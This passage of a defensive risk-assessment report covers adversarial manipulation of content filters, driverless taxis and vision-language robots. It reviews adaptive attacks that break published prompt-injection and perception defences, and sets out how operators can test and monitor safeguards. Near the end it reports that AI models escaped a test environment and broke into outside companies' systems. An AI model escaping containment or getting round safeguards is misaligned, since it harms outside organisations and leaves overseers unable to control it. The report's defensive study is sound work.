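Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of difference when they sent the same 100 harmful requests to two chatbots under many settings. Under most settings, a single try succeeded near 20% of the time on average, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied widely, because some settings gave more requests a small chance of success. An assessor should therefore try each test picture several times and record the results for each picture. Even 199 may be too low for users who learn from each rejection, as the simulated adversary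 in *EvoHarmBench* did.

Published success rates may already include retries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Treating the 89% as the success rate per attempt and then adjusting it for repeated attempts would count the retries twice.

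Mistakes in judging the outcome also affect the rate. If a judge recognises a share *a* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *b* of failures as successes, then:

measured rate = *a* × true rate + *b* × (1 − true rate)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. For the image service, suppose the judge recognises 95% of real successes but also counts 20% of failures as successes, perhaps because it accepts pictures that the alteration has ruined. A measured rate of 40% then corresponds to a true rate of about 27%, and the single-attempt estimate falls from 126 missed pictures to 101.

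The quantities in the chain can also depend on one another, because people try more often where trying works. Suppose the 950 pictures divide equally between two categories. Users alter 10% of the pictures in the first category and succeed with 20% of those, and they alter 30% in the second and succeed with 60% of those. The averages are still 20% and 40%, and multiplying them gives 76 extra missed pictures, but the two categories together produce 95.

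The US Department of Homeland Security has estimated terrorism risk by multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, questions whether such formulas can direct protective spending well. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that attackers may respond to the defender's estimate. If the defender publishes a ranking of likely attacks, attackers may avoid those at the top, which would make the ranking wrong.

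People who respell a word to get past a filter or put a cone in front of a driverless taxi rarely read a risk assessment first. The chain gives a usable estimate for them if the assessor works it out separately for each kind of adversary and harm. It is less reliable for adversaries who plan.

### The taxi fleet, estimated from Denver

The Denver incidents offer a rare chance to start from real numbers. There were about 30 over roughly three months, and Waymo has just over 100 vehicles in the city, according to Attack of the Fanboy. That gives:

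30 ÷ (100 vehicles × 3 months) = 0.1 incidents per vehicle per month

At this rate, the invented fleet of 100 taxis would have 10 incidents a month. This prediction is unreliable because Waymo attributes every incident to the same person. If he stops, the rate could fall almost to zero. If the fleet doubles, he would have no more free time than before, so the city might still have 10 incidents a month, which would halve the rate per vehicle.

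The number of incidents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one man was responsible for all 30 in Denver. If such perpetrators appear independently, seeing one in three months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. At 30 incidents each, the expected number of incidents in three months could be anywhere from about 1 to 167. If the 30 incidents had been independent, the range would be only about 20 to 43. Even the wider range may be too high for a typical city, since Denver made the news because it had such a man.

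It makes more sense to estimate how many people would do this and how often each of them would. The assessor can then allow for imitation, since San Francisco's cone protesters put their method on TikTok, as Taylor reported. Suppose each person who traps taxis inspires an average of *m* others, and each of them causes 30 incidents. As long as *m* is below 1, the expected total is:

30 ÷ (1 − *m*)

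The 30 incidents eventually become 60 if *m* is 0.5 and 300 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the formula no longer works, and the number keeps growing until the police or the company stop it or people lose interest. Nobody has measured *m* for driverless taxis, so the assessor should show results for several values.

A coordinated event increases the harm more than it increases the average number of incidents. If someone traps 50 of the invented fleet's taxis on one evening each year, the average rises only from 10 incidents a month to about 14. Suppose the company's five remote workers again need four minutes per taxi. If the 50 stoppages happened separately, they would cause 200 minutes of waiting in total. When they all happen at once, the taxis wait an average of 22 minutes each, or 1,100 minutes in total.

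Crowds can also cause many incidents at once. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people vandalised Waymo's taxis and destroyed some of them by fire, according to Fortune (2025). Although this was vandalism rather than manipulation, it suggests that assessors should not treat hostile acts as independent. Incidents can also coincide without hostility. KQED describes dozens of driverless cars mistakenly gathering in a residential cul-de-sac in San Francisco and clogging the street. The assessor should therefore report separate estimates for an ordinary month and for an evening of coordinated incidents.

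### Severe outcomes that nobody has seen yet

A fleet may run for months without anyone using manipulation to cause a serious injury. Putting zero into the harm chain would then give an expected harm of zero, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

If an event has a chance *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is the upper 95% bound:

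(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works well when *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends it to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper co-written by the statistician James Hanley. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

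Suppose the invented taxi fleet completes 2,000 trips a day and has had no serious injury from manipulation in 90 days. The bound is 3 ÷ 180,000, or one injury in 60,000 trips. The fleet makes that many trips in 30 days, so its record is compatible with an average of one serious injury a month. Lowering the bound to one a year would take three years without a serious injury from manipulation.

The bound is a limit, and using it as an estimate causes other mistakes. A sign that caused no failures in 30 track runs has a bound of about 10%, while one that caused none in 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%. Ranking them by their bounds would make the first look 100 times as dangerous, though the only known difference is that the team tested it less. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such cautious figures in later decisions can backfire.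 They recommend Bayesian estimates, which combine the results with existing knowledge, such as how similar signs affected similar cars.

That approach requires real prior knowledge of cars. Without it, the estimate depends on which starting assumption is chosen. After 300 clean runs, assuming at the outset that every failure rate is equally likely gives an estimate of 1 in 302. Another standard assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives 1 in 602.

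An adversary who can choose when to act causes a deeper problem, because the bound assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Suppose an altered sign always fools a taxi in one kind of light at one junction, and never otherwise. If that light occurs 0.5% of the time, there is a 22% chance that 300 randomly timed runs will all miss it. The team would then report a bound of 1%, which is correct for randomly timed encounters. But that light occurs for about 44 hours a year, and an adversary who knows about it can wait for it and have a nearly 100% chance of success.

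Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker, who acts only on days when the chance of success is high enough. A more patient attacker waits longer but succeeds more often. The chance that an attempt succeeds therefore depends on when the attacker decides to try, and random testing cannot measure that. Similarly, a seller of pornography might try each picture on a throwaway account before posting it on the main one. Nearly every picture posted on the main account will then get through, although the filter's measured attack success rate is only 40%.

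Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the range of things an attacker might plausibly know. In one of their invented examples, an attacker can choose between two plans, with a 30% and a 60% chance of success. A defender who relies on those figures spends everything on stopping the second plan. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the second plan would work, there is a 40% chance that they will switch to the first. Dividing the defence between the two plans then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 if everything is spent on stopping the second.

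Few operators face anything on that scale, but they can apply the same reasoning to rare crashes. An assessor can report what the taxi does in the worst conditions the tests found and give a range for how many people might seek out those conditions. Multiplying the two into a single expected number of deaths would hide how little anyone knows about the number of people.

### What incident records miss

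An assessor who wants a real figure for the share attempted will probably look at records of past incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

The OECD monitor's monthly count is higher than the AI Incident Database's annual count largely because the two gather and count events differently. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes software that searches a news service covering more than 150,000 articles a day. The monitor includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, and its editors combine reports about the same event.

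Neither count is a rate. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. A change in any of these could explain the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately and compare their growth. They consider trends more reliable than totals, provided the gaps in reporting stay about the same.

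The gaps can change. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that 148 entries added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because he had searched that country's news for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The additions contain little about manipulated machines. Judging by their titles, at least 16 of the 18 entries on robots, vehicles and other physical systems concern accidents or malfunctions.

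One entry can also represent anything from a single victim to thousands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) treats Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 accounts as one incident. It is dated 7 July, when the company acknowledged the bans, although they had begun in May. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 described safety tests rather than real users.

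Both collections depend on news coverage. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage, as Atherton told *Time*. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that the databases capture sudden, alarming events better than harm that builds up slowly. A chat filter that lets through a little abuse every day is unlikely to make the news.

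Platform transparency reports come closer to direct measurement, and Mengesha and colleagues rank them, along with vehicle crash filings, among the strongest sources. But they have a serious weakness for measuring evasion, because a platform can count only the harmful posts it finds. If users of the invented image service start altering pictures to evade the filter, its daily catches fall from 950 to 874. A transparency report would show this as an 8% drop in harmful pictures, which would look like progress. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an AI incident index for insurers, also describes the opposite problem. A company that spends more on detection finds and reports more, so its figures may rise while harm falls. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms also count notices from users, and several notices may concern the same post.

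Vehicle records have gaps of their own. A crash filing starts with a crash, so a taxi that stands among cones for 20 minutes would not normally appear in one. Police records depend on someone calling the police. In Chandler, Arizona, police knew of 21 incidents over two years in which people had harassed Waymo's test vehicles, but the drivers usually called the company's dispatch centre first, according to The Drive's *People Rage Against Waymo Self-Driving Cars by Pointing Guns at Them*. The Denver incidents would produce very different rates depending on the record:

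| Record | Denver incidents | Rate per vehicle per month |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own count | About 30 | 0.1 |
| Cases Waymo took to the police | 7 | 0.02 |
| News-based database, if editors grouped them | 1 | 0.003 |
| Crash filings, if no vehicle collided | 0 | 0 |

The operator's own records are the best source in the table for the number of incidents, though outsiders usually cannot check them. Even these records don't solve the problem of predicting how many such people there will be. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range calculated from Denver's single perpetrator, about 1 to 167 incidents in three months, is wider than that.

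These records all leave out successful evasion that nobody noticed. A trapped taxi is visible, but a picture that gets past a filter and draws no complaint looks like any other published picture. An operator can search for such pictures by having people review a random sample of what the filter passed, but the sample has to be large. In the invented image service, 126 harmful pictures are hidden among some 998,000 published each day. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 1.3 of them on average and would have a 28% chance of containing none. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none would still be compatible with about 300 missed pictures a day.

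Another method takes less work and uses the failed attempts. Suppose reviewers find 114 altered pictures among those the filter caught in a day, and the tester has measured a success rate of 40%. Those 114 are the 60% that failed, so users altered 190 pictures in total and 76 got through. The method works only if real users succeed as often as the tester did. If their alterations work 80% of the time, the same 114 failures imply 570 altered pictures, and 456 got through.

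## Choosing safeguards and checking that they hold

An operator can make each attempt at manipulation less likely to succeed, allow fewer attempts, or correct failures sooner. Most of these safeguards also affect people who aren't manipulating anything, so the operator has to weigh that effect against the protection the safeguards provide. It makes sense to start with the changes that take the least work.

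### Lowering the threshold

The easiest change for the invented image service is to lower its filter's threshold. In the single-attempt estimate, users get 76 altered pictures a day past the filter. Suppose a lower threshold catches half of them but doubles the number of harmless pictures flagged, from 999 to 1,998:

(1,998 − 999) ÷ 38 ≈ 26 wrongly flagged pictures for each altered picture recovered

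The filter now catches 912 harmful pictures a day instead of 874, but its total flags rise from 1,873 to 2,910, so the share that are correct falls from 47% to 31%. If reviewers can check 2,000 flags a day, the backlog grows by 910 every day.

Whether a ratio of 26 to 1 is acceptable depends on what a flag does. Delaying 26 pictures for an hour each, until somebody looks at them, may be worth it to stop one intimate picture, but suspending 26 accounts probably isn't. The operator could therefore lower the threshold only for the most serious categories, after hiring enough reviewers.

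The benefit may also shrink, because people whose altered pictures no longer pass can alter them further, while the extra false flags remain. If half of the 38 recovered pictures get through again, there will be about 53 extra false flags for each picture still caught.

### Retraining on manipulated examples

A developer can add correctly labeled manipulated examples to the training data and retrain the filter. Zhu and colleagues did this with their TaeBench comments and two toxicity classifiers. The share of altered toxic comments that went undetected fell from 75.0% to 14.6% for a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, and from 54.3% to 23.3% for Detoxify. Both classifiers did almost as well as before on ordinary comments.

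Retraining raised the share of altered harmless comments that Detoxify flagged from 1.6% to 23.0%. When the researchers also trained it on altered harmless comments, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, the share fell to 4.0% and the miss rate stayed at 23%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because these shares appear to come from a set of only 126 comments, of which 2, 29 and 5 were flagged. The DistilBERT classifier still flagged 53% of altered harmless comments after the same training.

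Harmless examples also take more computing time to generate. For one classifier, they took 406 hours, compared with about 30 for the altered toxic comments. A developer in a hurry might leave out the harmless examples and end up with a filter that blocks far more innocent people.

*EvoHarmBench* found much less benefit from retraining. Its researchers tuned three small models on 5,000 posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, and then tested them against the adversary that rewrites posts over twelve rounds:

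| Model | Successful rewrites before tuning | Successful rewrites after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Both results can be true because TaeBench is a fixed set of attacks, while the adversary in *EvoHarmBench* adapts. The TaeBench comments used for training and testing came from the same 25 attack methods, and nobody changed the test comments after seeing what the retrained classifiers caught.

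Suppose a filter is vulnerable to ten kinds of disguise and retraining fixes eight. On a fixed test set that uses all ten equally, the attack success rate falls from 100% to 20%. Someone who tries the disguises in random order will still find one that works, after an average of 3.7 attempts instead of one.

The two experiments also differed in their training data, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Zhu and colleagues added nearly 200,000 altered comments. The 5,000 platform posts in the other experiment were ordinary moderation data, not selected for their disguises. Testing the retrained TaeBench classifiers against an adaptive adversary would help to separate the two explanations, but neither team did this.

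*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against patterned patches that mislead image detectors. Training on a wider variety of patches improved existing defences by about 15% on a standard accuracy measure, but adaptive attacks could still substantially bypass them. Retraining is therefore worth doing for known patches, as long as the operator expects to repeat it.

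### Adding a different filter and human review

A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several signals and sending uncertain or high-risk cases for further review. They did not test this arrangement, but their results partly support it. One simple edit got 44% of flagged pornographic images past Amazon's service but only 6% past Google's and 8% past OpenAI's, so a platform that used two of these services would have stopped most of the images that got past Amazon's. However, another edit succeeded more than 30% of the time against all three at a similarity limit of 0.6.

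Text filters also share many weaknesses. In *EvoHarmBench*, about half of the rewrites aimed at one leading model also got past another. An adversary facing both filters can look for wordings that pass both.

Human reviewers can recognise a disguise that neither filter detects, but only if the picture reaches them. If the filter scores a manipulated picture as clearly harmless, the picture is published without review. The operator can send reviewers three groups of pictures that the filter passed: those that scored just below the threshold, those spreading unusually fast, and a small random sample. Reviewing fast-spreading pictures shortens the exposure when the filter fails, though it doesn't improve the filter. It does little for someone victimised by a former partner, because the picture may only ever reach a few people.

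### Limiting attempts and explanations

Retraining works better when people have fewer attempts. In the example of ten disguises with two left unfixed, a person succeeds 53% of the time with three attempts and 20% of the time with one. For the image service, allowing one attempt instead of three would reduce the number of harmful pictures missed from 199 to 126 a day.

Limiting the number of rejected posts per account won't stop repeated attempts to get past the filter if opening another account takes minutes. The service can also use perceptual hashes to recognise new versions of a picture it has already rejected, whichever account sends them. But if the filter wrongly rejects a popular picture, this would lock out everyone who shares it. Account limits also fall hardest on people whose posts the filter often misjudges, such as health educators, so rejections that a reviewer overturns should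 not count towards the limit.

Operators often keep rejections vague so that adversaries learn less from them. On the image service, this would hide the reason for rejection from the uploaders of 874 harmful pictures, 114 of them altered, and from the uploaders of 999 harmless ones. The uploaders of harmless pictures can't correct a mistake or write a useful appeal if they don't know which rule the filter applied.

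Nobody has shown how much vague rejection messages hinder an adversary. *EvoHarmBench* gave its adversary written reasons and did not repeat the test without them. Someone who sees only that a picture was rejected can still try another version. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and offer an appeal, but withhold the score and the part of the picture that triggered the rejection. An honest user mainly needs to know the rule, while an adversary gains more from a score that shows whether each change helped.

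### Using account history

The operator can apply a stricter threshold to accounts with little history or with several confirmed violations. Suppose new accounts send 10% of the image service's harmless uploads but 60% of the altered pictures that get through. Lowering the threshold only for new accounts would catch 23 more altered pictures and add 100 false flags each day.

The next table compares this with the other options. The rows for a second filter assume that it wrongly flags 999 harmless pictures the first filter would have passed. They also assume that it recovers 60% of the altered pictures if its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, or 30% if they are closely related.

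| Change | Altered pictures recovered per day | Extra false flags per day | False flags per picture recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for everyone | 38 | 999 | 26 |
| Lower threshold for new accounts | 23 | 100 | 4 |
| Second filter, unrelated mistakes | 46 | 999 | 22 |
| Second filter, related mistakes | 23 | 999 | 44 |

Account history looks like the best trade-off here, but that depends on the invented 60%. A seller of pornography can let accounts age before using them, and a former partner may have a ten-year-old account with no violations. Every honest newcomer faces a stricter filter. The operator also has to remove mistaken violations from the record, or one wrongful flag will make the next more likely.

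### Sensors, maps and memory in vehicles

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. This helps only if one sensor can correct another, and the result depends on how the software combines them. Suppose someone can fool each of two sensors 20% of the time, independently:

| Rule for the car | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of planting a false one |
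|---|---|---|
| React if either sensor detects it | 4% | 36% |
| React only if both detect it | 36% | 4% |

Neither rule protects against both kinds of manipulation, and treating the sensors as independent is optimistic because both observe the same object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which Cao and colleagues used physical objects to evade every combined camera-and-LiDAR detector they tested. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues defeated all eight widely used perception algorithms they tested, some of which combined the two sensors.

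Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found a lack of defences that check whether a vehicle's sensors agree. Most of the studies covered a single type of sensor, and few took place in real conditions. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests eight manipulations of camera images and three of radar data from recorded drives. It alters only one sensor's data at a time and measures detection, so an operator would still need to test the car's response and coordinated manipulation of both sensors.

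Adding sensors won't help a driverless taxi surrounded by real traffic cones, because the sensors would be right to detect them. Radar can't read a painted sign, so a map is the useful second source for checking signs, though it costs money to keep current and is least reliable at new roadworks.

Checking for consistency over time by requiring more detections makes false signs harder to plant but real signs easier to hide. In the earlier example of a car that captures 20 frames of a sign and remembers it after one detection, attempts to hide a real sign succeeded 12% of the time and attempts to plant a poor false one succeeded 88% of the time. If the car needs five detections, the false sign's success rate falls to 4%, but the hiding attack's rises to 96%. These figures treat the frames as independent. An operator should choose the number of detections separately for each type of sign, since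 missing a stop sign and detecting one that isn't there do different kinds of harm.

### Refusing commands from text in view

A robot that uses a vision-language model needs to ignore misleading notices but still follow useful ones. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* tested a safeguard that removed every visible instruction before the model planned its actions. The model then followed none of the misleading instructions, but it followed none of the helpful ones either.

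The paper instead proposes calling the model three times, first to list the text and symbols in the picture, then to judge whether they are a legitimate warning or a distraction, and finally to plan the action. When GPT-4o edited the images, misleading text succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, and the model followed helpful text 81% to 100% of the time, depending on its wording.

Using only one of these steps can make a system worse. With only the listing step, the success rate of misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0% on Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% on Claude. With only the judging step, both models ignored almost all helpful text. Even with all the steps, DeepSeek's small model followed only 38% of helpful text.

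Most of these measurements come from image editing and simulated household tasks, so they are weak evidence about vehicles. The two extra calls also take time. If each added about half a second, a car at 30 mph would travel another 13 metres before acting. UC Santa Cruz leaves two further ideas for future work, authenticating text and checking it against the machine's mission.

A simpler rule would allow text in view to slow or stop a machine but never to start a movement or override a detected obstacle. This would prevent a drone from acting on a notice that marks a crowded roof as safe. But it would also let anyone with a printed notice stop the machine, which would create a new problem for an operator of driverless taxis.

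### Remote help

The main cost of remote help is keeping enough workers available for the rare evenings when many taxis get stuck. At four minutes per taxi, the invented company would need 20 workers to deal with 50 stuck taxis in ten minutes, but it has five. With about 10 incidents in an ordinary month, the 15 extra workers would have almost nothing to do. Training other staff to help in an emergency would probably cost less, and the company can test the arrangement with a drill.

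### How claims about defences fail

Researchers have often reported good results for defences that failed once someone designed an attack against them. Zhang and colleagues describe three rounds of such tests in image recognition. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen they tested from 2018 to 2020.

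The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat most of 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attacks that changed after each result succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks had rarely beaten. That paper proposes its own defence, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses in the others.

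Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their adversary large computing resources. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop a teenager who makes only three attempts, so an operator shouldn't reject it for that failure alone. But an operator can't determine which adversaries it will stop by testing it on old attacks.

Even completely honest developers may test their own safeguards only against the attacks they had in mind. *Position* (2025), a paper on provable defences, argues that most defences respond to specific attacks, so an adversary can switch to another. For example, the three-step safeguard for text in view gave only partial protection when the researchers used full access to a model to make nearly invisible changes to the picture. Misleading instructions still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, compared with 85% to 94% without the safeguard.

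A mathematical guarantee avoids some of these problems, but only for the changes it covers. According to Zhang and colleagues, one leading type of guarantee requires a lot of computing and typically fails to cover even some changes too small for a person to notice. It does not protect against an adversary who can make obvious changes.

A claim can also be true of one component but provide little evidence about the service as a whole. *ReasonBreak* reports that cleaning up corrupted text substantially reduced attacks on a driving model, but acknowledges that this does not address adaptive attacks or manipulated images. An operator who buys that safeguard protects the text input but leaves the cameras as exposed as before.

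### Checks before accepting a claim

An adaptive test should begin without the safeguard, to confirm that the testers can beat the unprotected system. If they can't, a low success rate afterwards may only mean that they are poor adversaries. The testers then learn how the safeguard works and get the attempts and feedback set by the threat model, and they keep changing their approach until further rounds stop improving their results. An operator should accept a claim only if the answers to these questions are satisfactory:

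1. Did the testers design attacks against this safeguard, or only reuse old ones?
2. Did someone other than its developer or seller run the test?
3. What were the success rates with and without the safeguard, for the same adversary and number of attempts?
4. How many harmless items did it block, including respelled posts, medical pictures and genuine warning signs?
5. Did the test cover the whole service or machine, and which part stopped each attack?
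6. Which changes does the claim exclude, and could a likely adversary make them?
7. What does the safeguard cost in delay, computing and staff time?
8. Which version did the testers use, and does the operator run the same one?

The fourth question matters because a system can seem more robust just by refusing more requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attributes much of one chatbot's apparent advantage over its successor to the older chatbot's higher refusal rate. Asking about versions also matters because, in the same study, attack success fell from 5.76% to 2.72% with a new model and then rose to 8.19% after a minor update.

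### Signs that a safeguard has stopped working

The operator should repeat a small adaptive test after every update and at regular intervals. With 200 fresh altered pictures each time, a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50% is only just larger than chance would explain, so smaller changes need a bigger sample. Between tests, some changes in the records deserve investigation:

- The filter catches fewer harmful items, but users report as many as before, or more.
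- Harmful items that users report increasingly have scores just below the threshold.
- Reviewers find more harmful items in the random sample of what the filter passed.
- Rejected users succeed after fewer attempts, or many accounts begin posting items with the same disguise.
- Reviewers overturn a growing share of flags, which may mean that someone is triggering them deliberately.
- A fixed set of harmless test items gets different results although the operator changed nothing, which suggests that the vendor has updated the model.
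- Taxis stop repeatedly at one place or time of day, or remote workers keep resolving the same kind of stoppage.

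## What laws and standards ask of an assessor

Laws determine whether an adversary, or a tester imitating one, risks prosecution, and what an operator has to prove about its defences. Most of the relevant laws are written for cases where an attacker breaks into something, so they fit poorly when someone only shows a machine a sign.

### Whether tricking a machine counts as hacking

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One provision bans obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Another bans intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command".

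Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, applied the Act to invented cases. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and crashes, injuring a person. In another, a shoplifter wears makeup that makes the shop's face-recognition cameras mistake her for someone else, although the staff see nothing unusual.

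A court could convict the founder by treating the altered sign as "information" that he transmitted to the car. Courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at risk, as in *United States v. Mitra*, where they applied it to a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system. The Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software.

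But he bypassed no security and broke no terms of service, and calling a change in the scenery a transmission is a stretch. In *United States v. Kane*, a man had found that he could make a poker machine declare him the winner by pressing its buttons in a certain order. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Act because he had not bypassed any protection.

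Calo and colleagues consider the two sides about equally strong, but they worry about the consequences if the prosecution won. Its reasoning would seem to cover the shoplifter too. It might also cover a traveller whose makeup keeps airport cameras from recognising her, because the Act does not always require proof of harm when the computer belongs to the government. If courts interpreted the Act broadly to protect cars, it could therefore also punish people who manipulate surveillance systems as a form of dissent.

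For online services, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reached the firmer conclusion that, of eight kinds of attack, only evasion broke neither provision, whether the first was read narrowly or broadly. Someone who sends a misleading picture to an image-recognition service does not get past any barrier, and a wrong answer does not damage the service or its data.

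That conclusion depends on their assumption that the service's terms did not forbid misleading inputs. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), although the Court left open whether limits written into a contract can count.

Their reasoning also fits a filter better than a vehicle, because a filter keeps working after it gives a wrong answer, while a taxi stuck among cones is out of service. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that putting down a cone transmits information. Unless public safety was at risk or another exception applied, the prosecutor would also have to show at least $5,000 of damage. In Denver, where prosecutors at first called the case a civil matter, some reported costs are below that figure and others are above it.

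Recent US policy doesn't settle the question. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. That priority doesn't address people who deceive an AI system.

### A road-safety offence in the UK

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties the crime to danger on the road instead of access to a computer. It builds on an existing offence in England and Wales of causing danger to road users, which covers people who deliberately put things on a road or interfere with traffic signs when the danger is obvious. Under the new offence, such a person faces up to 14 years in prison if their conduct makes an authorised automated vehicle commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone.

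The defaced stop sign fits this offence well, and the makeup falls outside it, so a court would not have to draw the line that troubled Calo and colleagues. But it covers little of what people have done to driverless taxis so far. Trapping a taxi among cones for 20 minutes would not qualify if nobody was badly hurt. If a false sign makes a car brake and another car hits it from behind, the prosecution would have to show that the braking was an infraction. The provision had not come into force by May 2026.

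The same Act extends the older offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to include software and equipment for controlling the vehicle from outside. Someone who alters a sign or stands in front of a car does not tamper with either.

Parliament could have made it a crime to obstruct an automated vehicle. Several consultation respondents wanted this, according to an analysis published by the Scottish Law Commission, and some suggested using the vehicle's recordings as evidence. One respondent, Charles Fox, argued that people would learn to take priority over a completely safe vehicle every time, and it would make no progress. The charity Sustrans objected to new laws that would stop people crossing roads where they wish. Another group pointed out that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway. These objections also apply to the road workers and pedestrians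 in the taxi company's threat model, because an offence aimed at pranksters could also criminalise people with an ordinary reason to be in the road.

### Legal risks for the tester

The US anti-hacking law has no exception for research. In BTLJ's 2020 interview *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, David O'Hair, a co-author of the paper it discusses, said the big issue was potential liability for testing and research. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that strict terms of service mainly deter honest researchers, who read them, while malicious users ignore them.

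In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging people for security research done in good faith. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. A tester therefore needs the operator's written consent that lists the accounts, dates and kinds of manipulation it covers. A test on a public road also needs permission from whoever controls the road, since an altered sign could mislead drivers who aren't part of the test.

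Testers who use AI agents as adversaries also risk the agents breaking into outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached three organisations' systems during tests. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company which switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks could be liable for recklessness, although no court has decided this. They advise companies to record, before a test begins, the risk assessment, the containment measures and the people who approved the test. A program that only rewords posts is far less dangerous than one told to find software vulnerabilities, but it should still have access only to the service under test.

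### What large platforms owe under the EU's Digital Services Act

The US anti-hacking law creates no liability for making a product that is easy to attack. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies for poor data security, could treat a product that is too easy to trick as a separate unfair practice. In the EU, the largest platforms already have a more direct duty.

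Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks from their service at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections and fundamental rights. Providers must also assess them before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The assessment must examine how "intentional manipulation" of the service, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation, affects those risks. Providers must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

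This wording covers both evasion, as when a network reworks banned pictures until they pass the filter, and false triggering, as when a network submits hundreds of false complaints to silence a critic. The European Commission used this part of the law in December 2024, when it opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over coordinated manipulation of its recommendation system during elections.

Article 35 requires a platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These can include testing its algorithms and changing how it moderates content. The platform must consider how the measures affect fundamental rights. If the invented image service lowered its threshold, and were large enough for these duties to apply, its assessment would have to cover the extra harmless pictures flagged as well as the extra altered ones caught.

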